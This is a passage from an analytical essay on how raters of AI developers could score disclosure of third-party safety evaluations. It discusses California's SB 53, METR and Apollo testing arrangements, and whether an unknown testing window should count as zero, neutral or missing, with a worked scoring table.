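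This makes it harder for a developer to leave outsiders unsure whether anyone else assessed a model for catastrophic risks. If a report doesn't mention evaluators, a rater can ask whether the developer used none or failed to comply. The rule on redactions is also stricter than METR's terms for its pilot, which allowed companies to remove details without marking the removals.

The law does not require developers to use evaluators or to give them a minimum number of days. It also doesn't specify whether the "extent" of their involvement includes dates, so a developer might argue that naming the evaluator and the subject of its evaluation is enough. The duty does not apply to the evaluator, which may still need the developer's permission to say that its testing window was too short.

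SB 53 helps a rater establish that an evaluation took place, but it leaves the example's rates of permission and complaint roughly unchanged. A rater should therefore not treat silence under this law as though it came from the mandatory system in the table's last row. That system would require evaluators to publish their own statement, which developers could not edit, of when they had access, whether they asked for more time and what they left unfinished. Apollo's new agreement with OpenAI partly meets this requirement, because Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess.

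### Zero, neutral or missing?

A rater that gives points for testing time has to decide how to score a developer whose testing time is unknown. Suppose a rating gives equal weight to a developer's own tests and to the time it gave evaluators, and two developers each score 0.6 for their own tests. Developer A's evaluator reports a window of eight business days, which is 40% of the EU's 20-day example, so A gets 0.4 for time. Nobody has published anything about developer B's window.

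| Treatment of B's missing figure | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Neutral, counted as 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Missing, left out of the average | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Scoring silence as zero gives developers the strongest reason to disclose. It is fair if the developer could have published the figure and chose not to, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's argument. But it would punish B if a government evaluator insisted on secrecy, or if an evaluator was too busy to test B's model.

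A neutral score avoids that, but it lets a developer with a short testing window do better by hiding it. In the example, B overtakes A even if B's evaluator had only two days. Leaving the figure out has the same drawback if the rater then prints B's total as though it were complete. The rater could instead show that B's total could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, and leave A and B unranked.

The rater can restore the incentive to disclose by scoring openness separately, based on facts the developer controls. A developer knows which evaluators tested its model, when their access began and ended, and whether they may comment freely. If it withholds these facts without a good reason, it should get zero for openness. The evaluator's opinion of the window would still count as missing, unless a law like the one in the example made silence reassuring.

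A rater would treat Apollo's verdict on Opus 4.6 as missing. Anthropic would get only partial credit for the summary it published with Apollo, because it did not state when Apollo's access ended. METR's missing report on Astra would not lower OpenAI's score for testing time. But if the rater asked OpenAI why there was no report and got no answer, the rater could lower OpenAI's openness score.
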